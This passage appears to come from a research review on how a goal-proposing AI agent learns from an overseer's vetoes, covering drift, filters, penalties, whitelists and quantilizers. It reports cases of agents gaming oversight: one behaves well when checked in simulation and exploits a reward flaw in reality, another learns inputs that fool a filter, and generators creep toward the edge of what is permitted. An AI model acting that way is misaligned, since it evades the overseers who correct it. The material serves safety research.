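With the 50 vases as the possible items and $\theta = 0.5$, each veto has probability 0.06 under the narrow rule and 0.02 under the broad one. Three vetoes then favor the narrow rule by 27 to 1, compared with only 2.7 to 1 at $\theta = 0.1$. In two experiments, most people generalized as if they mixed the two assumptions, though in widely varying proportions. Lewis and Frank found in a replication that people generalize more narrowly from an example when a knowledgeable teacher chose it, although the effect was smaller than in the original experiment. A goal generator wouldn't have to guess how its examples were chosen, because its designer could record whether the agent or the overseer chose each one.

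A single blue vase would be more useful than any number of white ones. If the overseer follows one of the two rules without mistakes, a vetoed blue vase eliminates the narrow rule and an accepted one eliminates the broad rule. A veto would still leave other possibilities, such as a rule against only white and blue vases, and the agent would need a preference for simple rules to dismiss them. The agent also has to keep a record of both vetoes and acceptances. Absolute Zero Reasoner's proposer could not make this comparison, because its store leaves out rejected programs.

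When a language model is shown its vetoes, what it infers depends on how it reads a list of refusals. Padmanabhan and colleagues gave five models sets of numbers from a hidden rule, such as 2, 16 and 4, which could be powers of two or just even numbers. The models showed no strong preference for the narrower rule unless the prompt encouraged them to consider the possible rules, for example by listing the properties of each number. The narrower reading is correct in that game but would be an error for vetoes on an agent's own proposals. A designer who lists candidate rules next to the vetoes to help the model generalize might therefore lead it to read the vetoes too narrowly.

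*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) found a different problem when it compared OpenAI's o1-mini with people on the same kind of game. Given one number, people extended the concept to nearby numbers or to numbers that shared a property, while o1-mini rarely went beyond the number itself. With four examples, it matched a Bayesian model about as closely as people did. A goal generator that generalized like this might treat its first veto as a ban on that goal alone. But the models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may generalize better.

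### Treating an instruction as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) apply the same caution to objectives in *Inverse Reward Design*. They argue that a robot should treat its reward function as evidence of what its designer wants, and should take into account which situations the designer had in mind. In their example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests her reward function on maps with grass and dirt paths, but the robot later encounters lava, which she never considered.

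The method assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that lead to good behavior in the training environment. If $\tilde{w}$ stands for the weights Alice wrote down, $w^*$ for the weights that capture what she wants and $\tilde{M}$ for the training environment, then

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M})\right]\right).$$

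Here $\xi$ is a path the robot might take when it follows Alice's weights, and $\phi(\xi)$ describes the path by features such as the amount of grass it crosses. The expectation is therefore how well the robot would do by Alice's true standards, and $\beta$ is how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this around:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M})\, P(w^*).$$

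The training maps have no lava, so a reward function that punishes lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behavior there. Alice's choice is therefore no evidence about lava, and the robot should stay as uncertain about it as before. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' experiments, the robot sampled several sets of weights from its distribution over reward functions and chose a path that did well under the worst of them. On test maps with 5% lava, it entered lava less often than a robot that followed the stated reward literally, even when the designer had given it no way to detect lava as such.

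An agent that used this method on goals would not assume that a new kind of goal is allowed just because no veto covers it. But it would be too cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would also avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. That is a serious drawback for an autotelic agent, whose purpose is to try new things.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use one formula for many kinds of feedback, including a stated reward function and a press of the off switch. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it continue, so the robot should infer that the person preferred stopping. An overseer who vetoes a goal $g$ makes a similar choice between pursuing $g$ and doing nothing, written $\varnothing$. If $r$ is what the overseer values, then

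$$P(\text{veto} \mid r, g) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\varnothing))}{\exp(\beta\, r(\varnothing)) + \exp(\beta\, r(g))}.$$

In the vase example, suppose $\beta$ is 1, doing nothing is worth 0, and a goal that breaks a vase is worth −3 if the overseer minds about that vase and 1 otherwise. Breaking a white vase then has a 95% chance of a veto under both rules, so a veto favors neither. Breaking a blue vase has a 95% chance of a veto under the broad rule and a 27% chance under the narrow one. A veto on breaking a blue vase therefore favors the broad rule by 3.5 to 1, and an acceptance favors the narrow rule by about 15 to 1. Because the formula allows for mistakes by the overseer, one answer is no longer enough to be certain which rule is right.

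The inference depends on what the agent believes the overseer's alternatives were. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot doesn't observe the options a person was implicitly choosing between and may get them wrong. An overseer might veto a harmless goal because the agent has done it twice already or because there's no time left. If the agent assumed the alternative was doing nothing, it would wrongly conclude that the overseer disliked the goal itself. The overseer could prevent this kind of error by giving a reason with each veto.

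### Asking about borderline goals

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to fixing a mistaken objective. The best questions are often about borderline cases. If an agent has 100 goals ranked by how much food they waste, and doesn't know the cutoff for a veto, it may need 100 questions if it starts at the harmless end and asks about each goal in turn. It needs at most seven if it always asks about the middle of the remaining range. An answer that the agent thinks is equally likely to be yes or no provides one bit of information, while an answer it expects with 99% confidence provides about 0.08 bits on average.

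An agent that learns efficiently will therefore ask more and more about goals near the edge. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, observed this pattern in a simple navigation task with a goal region and a trap. Their system invents hypothetical behavior, asks a user to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and trains several neural networks to predict the labels. It looks for four kinds of behavior to ask about: behavior on which the networks disagree, behavior they rate highly, behavior they rate poorly, and behavior unlike anything the user has labeled. The questions chosen to maximize disagreement clustered around the boundaries of the goal and the trap.

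The agent started far from the trap in training but close to it in the test. With hypothetical questions, the system learned to classify every unsafe position as unsafe without visiting any of them, and the deployed agent never entered the trap. Agents limited to questions about places they had reached in training didn't learn about any unsafe positions and failed 75% of the time. When Reddy and colleagues removed each kind of question in turn, removing borderline questions hurt performance in navigation and digit recognition, but in a car-racing game the biggest loss came from removing questions about behavior the system already predicted to be bad. All the users were simulated and answered according to the true reward, so the experiments don't show how well people would judge hard cases.

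Measuring disagreement between networks also keeps the agent from wasting questions. An overseer might be inconsistent about some goal and veto it half the time. A single network that learned this would always be uncertain about the next answer, so an agent that asked about the goals it was most uncertain about would keep asking about this one. But if all the networks have learned that the chance of a veto is 50%, they agree, and the agent stops asking about that goal.

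In most autotelic designs, an agent can ask about a goal only by proposing it, and if the overseer accepts, the agent pursues it. An accepted goal near the cutoff therefore counts toward drift, even if the agent proposed it only to learn the rule. A separate channel for questions would avoid this. The agent could learn that the cutoff lies between goals 60 and 61 and still choose to practice goals below 40. An experimenter should count only the goals that the agent submits for pursuit, so that questions are not mistaken for drift.

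Even with the channel, a generator that earns more from goals near 60 still has an incentive to approach the cutoff. It could use its questions to find the cutoff and then propose goals right beside it. Language models may also need training before they use such a channel. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) describes them as rarely asking for feedback even when a task is ambiguous. Models trained on simulated conversations with a teacher were more likely to ask for missing information and less likely to answer prematurely.

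### Can vetoes cover what people value?

A result in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) helps to test Yudkowsky's doubt that labeled examples can cover what people value. In the paper, an agent faces a series of tasks with known rewards, but the person also has hidden values that apply to every task. The agent proposes a way to do each task, and if its proposal is worse than the best one by more than $\epsilon$, the person demonstrates the right behavior.

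The hidden values are a list of $d$ numbers. The agent keeps track of a region of lists that could be correct and acts as if the center were the true one. Each correction rules out everything on one side of the center, and the agent then draws the smallest ellipsoid around what remains. The new region has at most $e^{-1/(2(d+1))}$ times the volume of the old one. With three values, six corrections are enough to halve the region's volume, while with 100 values it could take about 140. Amin and colleagues prove that the total number of corrections is at most on the order of $d^2 \log(d/\epsilon)$, regardless of the tasks or their order. If the agent can choose the tasks, it needs only on the order of $\log(1/\epsilon)$ demonstrations, because it can run a binary search on all the values at once.

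A growing set of options therefore doesn't make general rules unlearnable by itself. The agent can face new tasks forever and still make a limited number of mistakes, as long as the new tasks involve the same $d$ values. But each demonstration shows the agent what it should have done, which is far more information than a veto gives. The proof also assumes that the agent already describes the world in terms of the features people care about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their method can't be expected to work unless the robot starts with some belief in a reward function close to the true one. A robot that described terrain only by its color values probably wouldn't have that belief.

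Yudkowsky's objection is strongest for an agent that has to learn its concepts from its vetoes. A language model already has a concept of waste, so it might need only a few vetoes to guess that the overseer objects to waste. It would still make errors where its concept differs from the overseer's, probably in borderline cases. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shares Yudkowsky's premise that nobody can write down the true reward exactly. In its framework, even a reward function inferred from people's choices is a proxy that may differ from what they want. A goal generator that optimizes against a rule it has learned can likewise find loopholes in it.

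Evidence from a medical question-answering system suggests that rules learned from corrections can help overall but fail badly on some questions. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a system that turns corrections into small reusable programs. After simulated corrections drawn from half of a set of clinical trials, its accuracy on values from the other half rose from 84.1% to 90.5%. In another test, the system wrongly applied a rule to a neighboring group of 17 questions, and its F1 score on them, which penalizes both wrong and missing answers, fell from 100% to 5.9%. The corrections included the right answers, so an agent that saw only vetoes would have less to learn from.

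An overseer can limit the damage by keeping the veto in place while the agent learns. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares learned restraint with fixed prohibitions in a mathematical model. The learner in the model counts how often its environment rewards the task and how often it rewards good conduct. It breaks a rule less often as it gains experience, but the rate never reaches zero. If it starts with no preference and the environment rewards good conduct 98 times in a row, it still has a 1% chance of choosing the task. A prohibition can bring the chance to zero, but the agent can't learn from experience that the prohibition was a mistake. Brennan and colleagues therefore see a place for both, depending on how bad one violation would be and how sure people are of the rule.

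They also find that later training can undo learned restraint if it rewards only the task, especially when the agent has limited memory. A goal generator that learns to stop proposing forbidden goals could end up in this position, because it gets no more vetoes while novelty or learning progress continues to shape its choices. It may gradually return to goals it had learned to avoid, until the overseer vetoes one again.

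## The view that drift depends on how rejection enters training

Yudkowsky's argument and Armstrong's reply both concern what an agent learns from prohibitions. On a third view, whether the agent drifts depends largely on how the developer lets vetoes affect training, if at all. A filter that only removes goals leaves the permitted ones in the same proportions as before. Drift starts when training changes the scores that determine those proportions, and its direction depends on how each update treats goals that resemble the vetoed one.

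### What a filter does to the odds

The KL penalty that keeps a model close to its starting behavior uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose a goal generator starts with probability $p_0(g)$ for each goal $g$, and $I(g)$ is the goal's interest, meaning whatever the design rewards, such as novelty or learning progress. The best compromise between interest and staying close to the start is then

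$$p_\lambda(g) = \frac{p_0(g)\, e^{\lambda I(g)}}{\sum_h p_0(h)\, e^{\lambda I(h)}}.$$

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives this formula for any score. It maximizes the average score minus $1/\lambda$ times the KL divergence, so a larger $\lambda$ means stronger optimization.

Now add a filter, with $b(g) = 1$ for permitted goals and 0 for forbidden ones. If the agent redraws until a goal passes, its accepted goals follow

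$$p_\lambda^{b}(g) = \frac{p_0(g)\, e^{\lambda I(g)}\, b(g)}{\sum_h p_0(h)\, e^{\lambda I(h)}\, b(h)}.$$

The denominator is the same for every goal, so it cancels when we compare two permitted goals, and their relative odds are the same as without the filter. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) point out in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* that the filtered distribution is the closest to the original of all distributions that never break the rule.

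For example, suppose ten goals, numbered 1 to 10, are equally likely at the start. Each goal's interest equals its number, and an overseer forbids goals 8 to 10. With $\lambda = 0.5$, each goal has weight $e^{g/2}$. Goal 7, the only one at the edge, makes up 9% of all proposals before the filter is on and 41% of accepted proposals afterward. It also makes up 41% of the twin's permitted proposals, so drift is zero.

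This holds only if the filter judges complete goals. A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, so a developer could instead block forbidden words as the model writes. Kim and colleagues show that this distorts the model's probabilities. Suppose a kitchen agent starts half its goals with "discard" and half with "slice". After "discard" it writes "food" 90% of the time and "peelings" 10% of the time, and after "slice" it always writes "potatoes". If the overseer forbids discarding food and a filter rejects complete goals, "discard peelings" makes up 9% of the goals that pass. If the filter instead blocks "food" after "discard", the model has to finish with "peelings", so that goal's share rises to 50% and the agent moves to the nearest unblocked goal without learning anything.

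### Stronger optimization

If training raises $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 2, the weights become $e^{2g}$ and goal 7 makes up 86% of accepted proposals. Goal 7 would also make up 86% of the permitted proposals of a twin that had sharpened equally, so this share alone does not establish drift. Checking this would require sampling many of the twin's proposals, since only about one in 400 would be permitted.

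In practice the two may not sharpen equally. The twin earns most of its reward from goal 10, and the filtered agent earns most of its reward from goal 7. If the filtered agent's generator keeps training on the goals the agent pursued, those updates strengthen goal 7. The veto then causes drift indirectly, by changing which goals supply the training data.

How much this matters depends on the training method. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that reinforcement learning tends to concentrate on a few acceptable outputs even when the ideal distribution contains many. The usual objective penalizes a model heavily for producing outputs outside the ideal distribution but hardly at all for neglecting outputs within it. Nothing protects variety when training omits a KL penalty, as Absolute Zero Reasoner does. Kruszewski and colleagues instead trained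 a model towards its original distribution with the wrong answers filtered out. On a benchmark of computer-checked proofs, some versions of this method solved more theorems within 256 attempts than any other method they compared. A developer could train a goal generator the same way, filtering out forbidden goals instead of wrong answers.

Sharpening is not always harmful. In an exact calculation with five possible outputs, Wahi found that raising $\lambda$ first increased true quality from 0.31 to about 0.67. Raising it further reduced quality to 0.40, as the model concentrated on rare outputs that the score overrated. When the score instead overrated an output that was already common, quality declined from the start. Concentrating on goal 7 is likewise a problem only if the overseer's rule is wrong more often about goal 7 than about goals 1 to 6.

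### Where a penalty sends the probability it removes

A penalized veto changes the scores themselves. Lowering the probability of a forbidden goal has to raise the probability of something else, and the standard update doesn't share the gain equally. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the rule for a model that assigns each option $k$ a raw score $z_k$ and converts the scores to probabilities $\pi(k)$. When training penalizes option $f$, the score of every other option changes by

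$$\Delta z_k \propto \pi(f)\,\pi(k).$$

Options that are already likely gain the most probability. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on how individual training steps change a network's predictions, calls this a squeezing effect, in which probability moves from unlikely options to the most likely one.

In the ten-goal example, suppose the generator starts with weights $e^{g/2}$, has a separate score for each goal, and receives −1 for each forbidden proposal and 0 for the rest. If training follows the average update in small steps, the veto rate falls from 78% towards zero. Goal 7 makes up 72% of accepted proposals when the veto rate reaches 25%, and 95% when it reaches 2%. A twin with no such training stays at 41%, so the penalty has by then caused 54 percentage points of drift, although goal 7 never received any reward.

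But the penalty moves probability to the most likely permitted goal, which may not be the nearest. Goal 7 gains here because interest rises with the goal's number. If the generator had started with a strong habit of proposing goal 2, the same penalties would have strengthened that habit and moved the agent away from the edge. Whether a penalized veto produces drift therefore depends partly on what the generator favored before the first veto.

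Experiments on mathematical reasoning suggest that the squeezing can be mild. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained one copy of a model only by penalizing its wrong answers and another only by rewarding its right ones. On a standard set of competition problems, penalties raised the share solved at the first attempt from 63.2% to 75.7%, and the share solved within 256 attempts stayed at 96.9%. Rewards raised the share solved at the first attempt to 74.1% but cut the share solved within 256 attempts to 91.2%. The penalized model's answers stayed about as varied as the original model's.

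Zhu and colleagues derive the same update rule as *Anchored Policy Optimization* but describe it as preserving the model's prior knowledge. Averaged over all possible answers, penalizing every wrong answer by 1 changes the scores the same way as rewarding every right answer by 1, because the two probabilities add up to 1. The difference between the copy trained on penalties and the copy trained on rewards must therefore come from training on limited samples and from other details of the updates. Rewards strengthen whichever right answers the model happened to produce, and penalties stop once the model makes no more mistakes.

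*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) offers another reason why results differ. It argues that penalties are a normal part of learning from preferences, and that squeezing becomes a problem when training keeps lowering the probability of an output that is already very unlikely. That can easily happen when developers train on a fixed list of bad examples. Vetoes are more like the penalties in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, because an overseer vetoes goals that the agent has just proposed. Still, solving a problem within 256 attempts shows only that the model can still produce some right answer. It doesn't show which right answers became more common, so it can't reveal a change like drift.

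### How far a penalty spreads

The calculation above gave each goal its own score, but in a neural network a penalty on one goal usually carries over to similar ones. Suppose the vetoes leave each goal with the score

$$S(g) = g - 12\, e^{-d/L},$$

where $d$ is the distance to the nearest forbidden goal (goal 8, for every permitted goal) and $L$ sets how far the penalty spreads. The three forbidden goals lose the full 12 points. With $L = 2$, goal 7 loses 7.3 points and scores −0.3, while goal 4 loses only 1.6 and scores 2.4, the highest of any permitted goal. With $L = 0.25$, goal 7 loses 0.2 and still scores highest.

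| | Best permitted goal | Goal 7's share, weights $e^{S/2}$ | Goal 7's share, weights $e^{2S}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 7 | 41% | 86% |
| Narrow penalty, $L = 0.25$ | 7 | 38% | 81% |
| Broad penalty, $L = 2$ | 4 | 6% | 0.2% |

The more broadly the penalty generalizes, therefore, the farther from the edge the agent ends up, and stronger optimization makes the difference larger. Goal 7 stops being the best permitted goal once $L$ exceeds about 0.42, where it receives about 9% of the full penalty. A narrow penalty leads the agent to patch its own scores, as Yudkowsky feared, while a broad one produces the behavior Armstrong hoped for.

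But more breadth doesn't always help. At $L = 12$, the penalty reaches all the permitted goals so evenly that goal 7 is the best of them again. The agent becomes reluctant about every goal, so it learns nothing from the veto about where the permitted goals end.

In real models, penalizing one output can also affect similar outputs. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) compared ordinary training on math problems with a version that ignored all penalties. On some questions, penalizing wrong answers kept the right answers from becoming much more likely, or even made them less likely. The wrong answers to those questions were often nearly correct, or had the right result in the wrong format. This effect is bad for math training, but an overseer would want it if the penalized outputs were forbidden goals and the similar outputs were borderline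 goals.

But the developer can't set $L$ directly. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a penalty's effect on another output depends on how strongly it pushes down the penalized output, how similarly the network processes the two outputs internally, and how likely the other output already was. The network may process outputs similarly even when the overseer considers them different, and vice versa, so a penalty on "waste food" might affect "taste food" but not the dishwasher goal.

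### Learning rules that ignore a supervisor

The previous calculations assume that the generator's training reflects the veto. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied whether that happens when a supervisor overrides an agent. They extended the usual model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent in state $s$ picks an action from its policy $\pi$, with a function $\mathcal{P}_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ that gives the probability of each action actually taking place. Without a supervisor, this is just $\pi(a \mid s)$. If the supervisor allows only some actions, then

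$$\mathcal{P}_A(a \mid \pi, s) = \begin{cases} \pi(a \mid s)/Z & \text{if } a \text{ is allowed} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $Z$ is the total probability of the allowed actions. This is the same operation as the goal filter. They call the extended model a modified-action Markov decision process.

Some common learning rules ignore the supervisor entirely. Q-learning estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action from the reward $\mathcal{R}(s,a)$ and the value of the best action in the next state $s'$:

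$$Q(s,a) = \mathcal{R}(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

Here $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The supervisor's function $\mathcal{P}_A$ doesn't appear in the equation. Q-learning assumes that the agent will be free to take the best next action, so it learns the policy that would be best in a world without a supervisor.

Sarsa, a related method, uses a particular next action instead of the best one. Virtual Sarsa uses the action that the agent's own policy would choose, so it ignores the supervisor, as Q-learning does. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that the supervisor lets through, so it accounts for future interventions but not for one in the current step. Evolution strategies, which vary whole policies and keep those that get more reward, adapt fully to the interventions.

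Langlois and Everitt tested all four in a small environment where the agent first chooses between simulation and reality. Doing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either place. If the agent chooses reality, the supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3.

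Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learned to choose reality and exploit the flaw in both places, so the supervisor kept catching them. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation and exploited the flaw there. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which behaved well in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. Each method learned the same policy in all 100 of its runs. Langlois and Everitt call the agents that ignored the supervisor arguably the most desirable, despite their lower reward, because their behavior made the flaw in the reward obvious.

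### From actions to goals

If we treat proposing a goal as an action, the result suggests that a developer could choose a learning rule that doesn't respond to vetoes. The effect of vetoes would also depend heavily on what the system records. Suppose the agent proposes goal 10, the overseer refuses, and the agent then draws and pursues goal 7. If the system logs only goal 7 and its reward, Q-learning has no evidence against goal 10. If it logs goal 10 with a reward of zero, Q-learning learns that proposing goal 10 is worthless. Langlois and Everitt make a similar point about an environment where a bottle of whisky makes the agent's later actions mostly random. The Q-learning agent drank the whisky, but would have avoided it if the system had recorded the actions the agent chose instead of those that took place.

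The proof does not apply to a permanent ban, because it requires the agent to take every action in every state infinitely often. Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, examines this condition for a supervisor that blocks moves on a grid. If the supervisor forbids moving right twice in a row, the agent can still try every move from every square, because it can reach each square by another route. If the supervisor allows a move right only after two moves up, the agent can never move right from the lower two rows, and it may never learn what those moves are worth.

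If an overseer refuses a goal only when the agent has just done it twice, the agent can still learn the goal's value. If the overseer always refuses goal 10, the agent's estimate of its value stays where it started, or changes only when the network updates its estimates for similar goals. The agent might then keep proposing goal 10 because the initial estimate was high, or drop it because the estimate was low, but neither would be a response to the veto.

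A more serious limit is that language-model proposers mostly learn by policy gradients, which adjust output probabilities directly. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, in one extra experiment, where the supervisor tended to carry out whichever of three actions the policy gave the lowest probability. Evolution strategies exploited this and earned 0.55 on average, Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa earned −0.46, and REINFORCE earned −0.54 with a policy unlike any of the others. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of REINFORCE's behavior to future work. The update rule for penalties is therefore a better guide to Absolute Zero Reasoner than the Q-learning results.

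The later paper *Discovering Agents* (2022) analyzes the same model using causal diagrams and notes that ignoring how the override works is generally suboptimal for the agent. A goal generator that plans ahead, or that competes with other versions of itself on total reward, might therefore start to respond to vetoes even if its designer didn't penalize them.

### The cost of leaving the generator alone

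A filter-only veto avoids drift in the ten-goal example, but 78% of the agent's proposals are forbidden for as long as it runs. If the filter misses 1% of these, then out of 1,000 proposals about 8 forbidden goals get through along with 218 permitted ones, so 3.5% of the goals the agent pursues are forbidden. If the filter misses 9%, matching the error rate of LMA3's reward function, 24% of the goals the agent pursues are forbidden.

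Stronger optimization makes this much worse. With weights $e^{2g}$, only 2 or 3 proposals in 1,000 are permitted. A filter that misses 1% of forbidden goals would let through about 10, so 80% of the goals the agent pursued would be forbidden. The filter's error rate would be the same as before, but it would have far more forbidden proposals to catch. The error rate may also rise if the generator learns anything about which proposals pass. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a trained filter.

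Training the generator doesn't make the filter unnecessary. Kim and colleagues point out that fine-tuning never reduces the probability of any output to exactly zero, so only a check on the finished output can guarantee that a rule holds. They therefore combine the two. They train the generator towards the filtered distribution and keep the filter in place for whatever forbidden outputs remain. If $p^*$ is the filtered distribution, $q$ the trained generator, $q_b$ the generator's output after filtering and $A$ the share of its proposals that pass, they prove that

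$$\text{KL}(p^* \,\|\, q) = \text{KL}(p^* \,\|\, q_b) - \ln A.$$

The first term on the right measures how much training has distorted the odds among permitted outputs, and the second measures how many proposals the filter rejects. In the ten-goal example, the original generator is 1.52 from the target, entirely because of rejected proposals. The generator trained by penalties until its veto rate reached 2% is still about 1.2 from the target, almost entirely because training concentrated its proposals on goal 7. To be within 0.1 of the target, a generator must have at least 90% of its proposals accepted and keep goal 7's share fairly close to its original 41%.

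In two text-writing tasks, Kim and colleagues' method raised the acceptance rate substantially while keeping the output close to the target. Describing the constraint in the prompt also helped, but seemed to reduce the output's variety more than training did. An autotelic agent would be harder to train this way because the target distribution depends on how interesting each goal is, which changes as the agent learns.

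## The view that goals should be approved rather than forbidden

Whether or not a developer trains the generator on vetoes, the agent can still pursue any goal that nobody thinks to refuse. Yudkowsky ended his argument about the nearest unblocked strategy by proposing to reverse this default. AIs would work inside "conservative categories" of strategies and goals that people have actively approved, instead of in the space of everything conceivable minus some exclusions. Under such a whitelist, an agent could not pursue an unfamiliar goal until someone approved it.

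Approving goals one at a time would be slow, since LMA3 alone produced about 9,000. The proposal is therefore to learn a category from some approved examples and let the agent pursue any goal within it.

### Drawing a category tightly

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* uses a guessing game to illustrate a conservative category, which is a simple category that admits as little as possible. Someone has a rule for numbers in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 fit it, while 4, 14 and 28 don't. The simple rule "all odd numbers" fits, but it also admits −1 and $9^{999}$, which are unlike any of the examples. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" admits only five new numbers, and "primes from 3 to 19" admits three. A rule that admits only the four examples would be safer still, but an agent following it could never do anything new.

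Loose boundaries are dangerous because an optimizer picks the most extreme option they allow. An agent that preferred large numbers would pick an enormous one under the first rule, but under either of the tighter rules it would pick 19, which is an approved example. The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor (2016) describes a system that sees 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and must then make a screwdriver. If it uses the simplest concept that separates the two groups, it might make a tiny one because that's cheaper. If it uses the narrowest possible concept, it might make none because it can't copy any example exactly.

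Approved examples can also exclude dangers that nobody has mentioned. If people teach an AI to make burritos by forbidding poisons, they may have to forbid botulinum toxin, ricin and radioactive iodine separately. If the AI instead learns only from burritos that are safe to eat, a tight boundary around those examples may exclude all three. In LMA3's kitchen, an overseer might approve slicing potatoes, peeling apples and putting leftovers in the fridge. The agent would then need approval to "pack potatoes and apples in the dishwasher", even if the overseer had never thought of that goal.

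But that depends on which category the agent learns. "Putting food in a kitchen appliance" covers both the fridge and the dishwasher. Taylor acknowledges that it isn't clear what counts as a reasonable conservative concept, but one option she mentions is to accept only unambiguously positive cases. If the two tighter rules in the number game were the only candidates, the agent would accept 7, 11 and 17, which fit both, and ask about 9 and 15.

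A narrow reading is easier to justify for approved examples than for vetoes, because the overseer can choose the examples. If the four numbers were random draws from the approved set, they would favor the primes over the odd numbers by $(9/7)^4$, or 2.7 to 1. But *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, a post about the burrito problem, calls random sampling too strong an assumption. People might show an agent only their tidiest goals.

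Yudkowsky considered conservatism an incomplete solution because a powerful optimizer could search an approved category for its most extreme member, and even a tight category might contain something dangerous. He suggested treating a goal as exceptional if it is the only one in its category with the property the optimizer is searching for, though he expected this definition to cause odd self-reference problems.

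### Sampling from trusted goals

Taylor, working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also proposed the quantilizer, which limits how hard an agent optimizes. As MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), explains, a quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as how likely a human is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected usefulness and picks at random from the top fraction $q$.

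For a goal generator, the actions are goals and their usefulness is how interesting they are. If $p(g)$ is the trusted probability of goal $g$ and $T$ is the top fraction, the agent proposes each goal with probability

$$Q(g) = \begin{cases} p(g)/q & \text{if } g \text{ is in } T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Let $c(g)$ be the harm that a goal does, which is never negative. The expected harm is then

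$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{g \in T} p(g)\,c(g) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_p[c],$$

because the sum leaves out the harm from goals outside $T$. If one trusted goal in 10,000 is harmful and $q = 0.01$, at most one proposal in 100 is harmful. The worst case occurs when all the harmful goals are among the most interesting 1%. An agent that always took the most interesting goal could propose a harmful one every time.

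This works even if the designer doesn't know which goals are harmful. The bound also applies to any other group of goals, including those near the edge. If 2% of trusted goals lie near the edge and $q$ is 0.1, near-edge goals can make up at most 20% of proposals, however long the agent trains. The agent may still favor the edge, and may reach 20% immediately if the interesting goals are there. But the penalized generator in the ten-goal example had no such limit, and goal 7 rose to 95% of its accepted proposals.

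Adding a veto to a quantilizer can weaken the bound. If the overseer vetoes half of the trusted goals and the agent quantilizes over the rest, each remaining goal becomes up to twice as likely. *Learning a concept using only positive examples* has an extreme example of this problem, in which a machine can make only dangerous burritos, so restricting the trusted distribution to what the machine can make guarantees a dangerous one.

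The bound also covers only one goal at a time. At a rate of one in 100, 10,000 proposals would include 100 harmful goals, where the trusted distribution would have produced one. Harm from a combination of goals is harder to limit. Lighting the stove and leaving the kitchen are each harmless alone but dangerous together. If the agent draws two goals independently with $q = 0.01$, a dangerous pair can be up to 10,000 times as likely as under the trusted distribution. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and an autotelic agent proposes goals repeatedly for as long as it runs.

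### When the trusted distribution is poor or changes

A quantilizer multiplies any harm in its trusted distribution. If one trusted goal in 50 is harmful, $q = 0.01$ gives no protection. The post *when to use quantilization* states the necessary assumption that people may forget to mention some failures when they specify a reward, but should at least remember the mistakes they often make themselves.

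In Wahi's five-output example, that assumption fails when the score overrates an output that is already common. Keeping the highest-scoring of up to 4,096 samples, which is similar to quantilizing with a small $q$, then gave lower true quality than random sampling.

Taylor says the main difficulty is finding a distribution that is safe to sample from but whose top 1% is still likely to accomplish the task. An autotelic agent could sample from people's own goals, but few datasets record what people would choose to practice in a toy kitchen. A language model could generate as many goals as needed, though *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) suggests that the model's choices would be a poor substitute for a person's.

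A further problem is that a model trained to imitate a trusted person is uncertain what that person would do. Suppose the person would never propose a certain harmful goal, but the model gives it a probability of one in 1,000. With $q = 0.01$, the agent could propose it one time in ten. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show a related weakness of the KL penalty in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. The penalty no longer reliably controls an advanced agent when the base model is a Bayesian prediction of a trusted policy. They found some supporting evidence when they fine-tuned a language model, though they considered the systems of 2024 too weak to show the full failure. They propose the principle "Don't do anything I mightn't do" instead.

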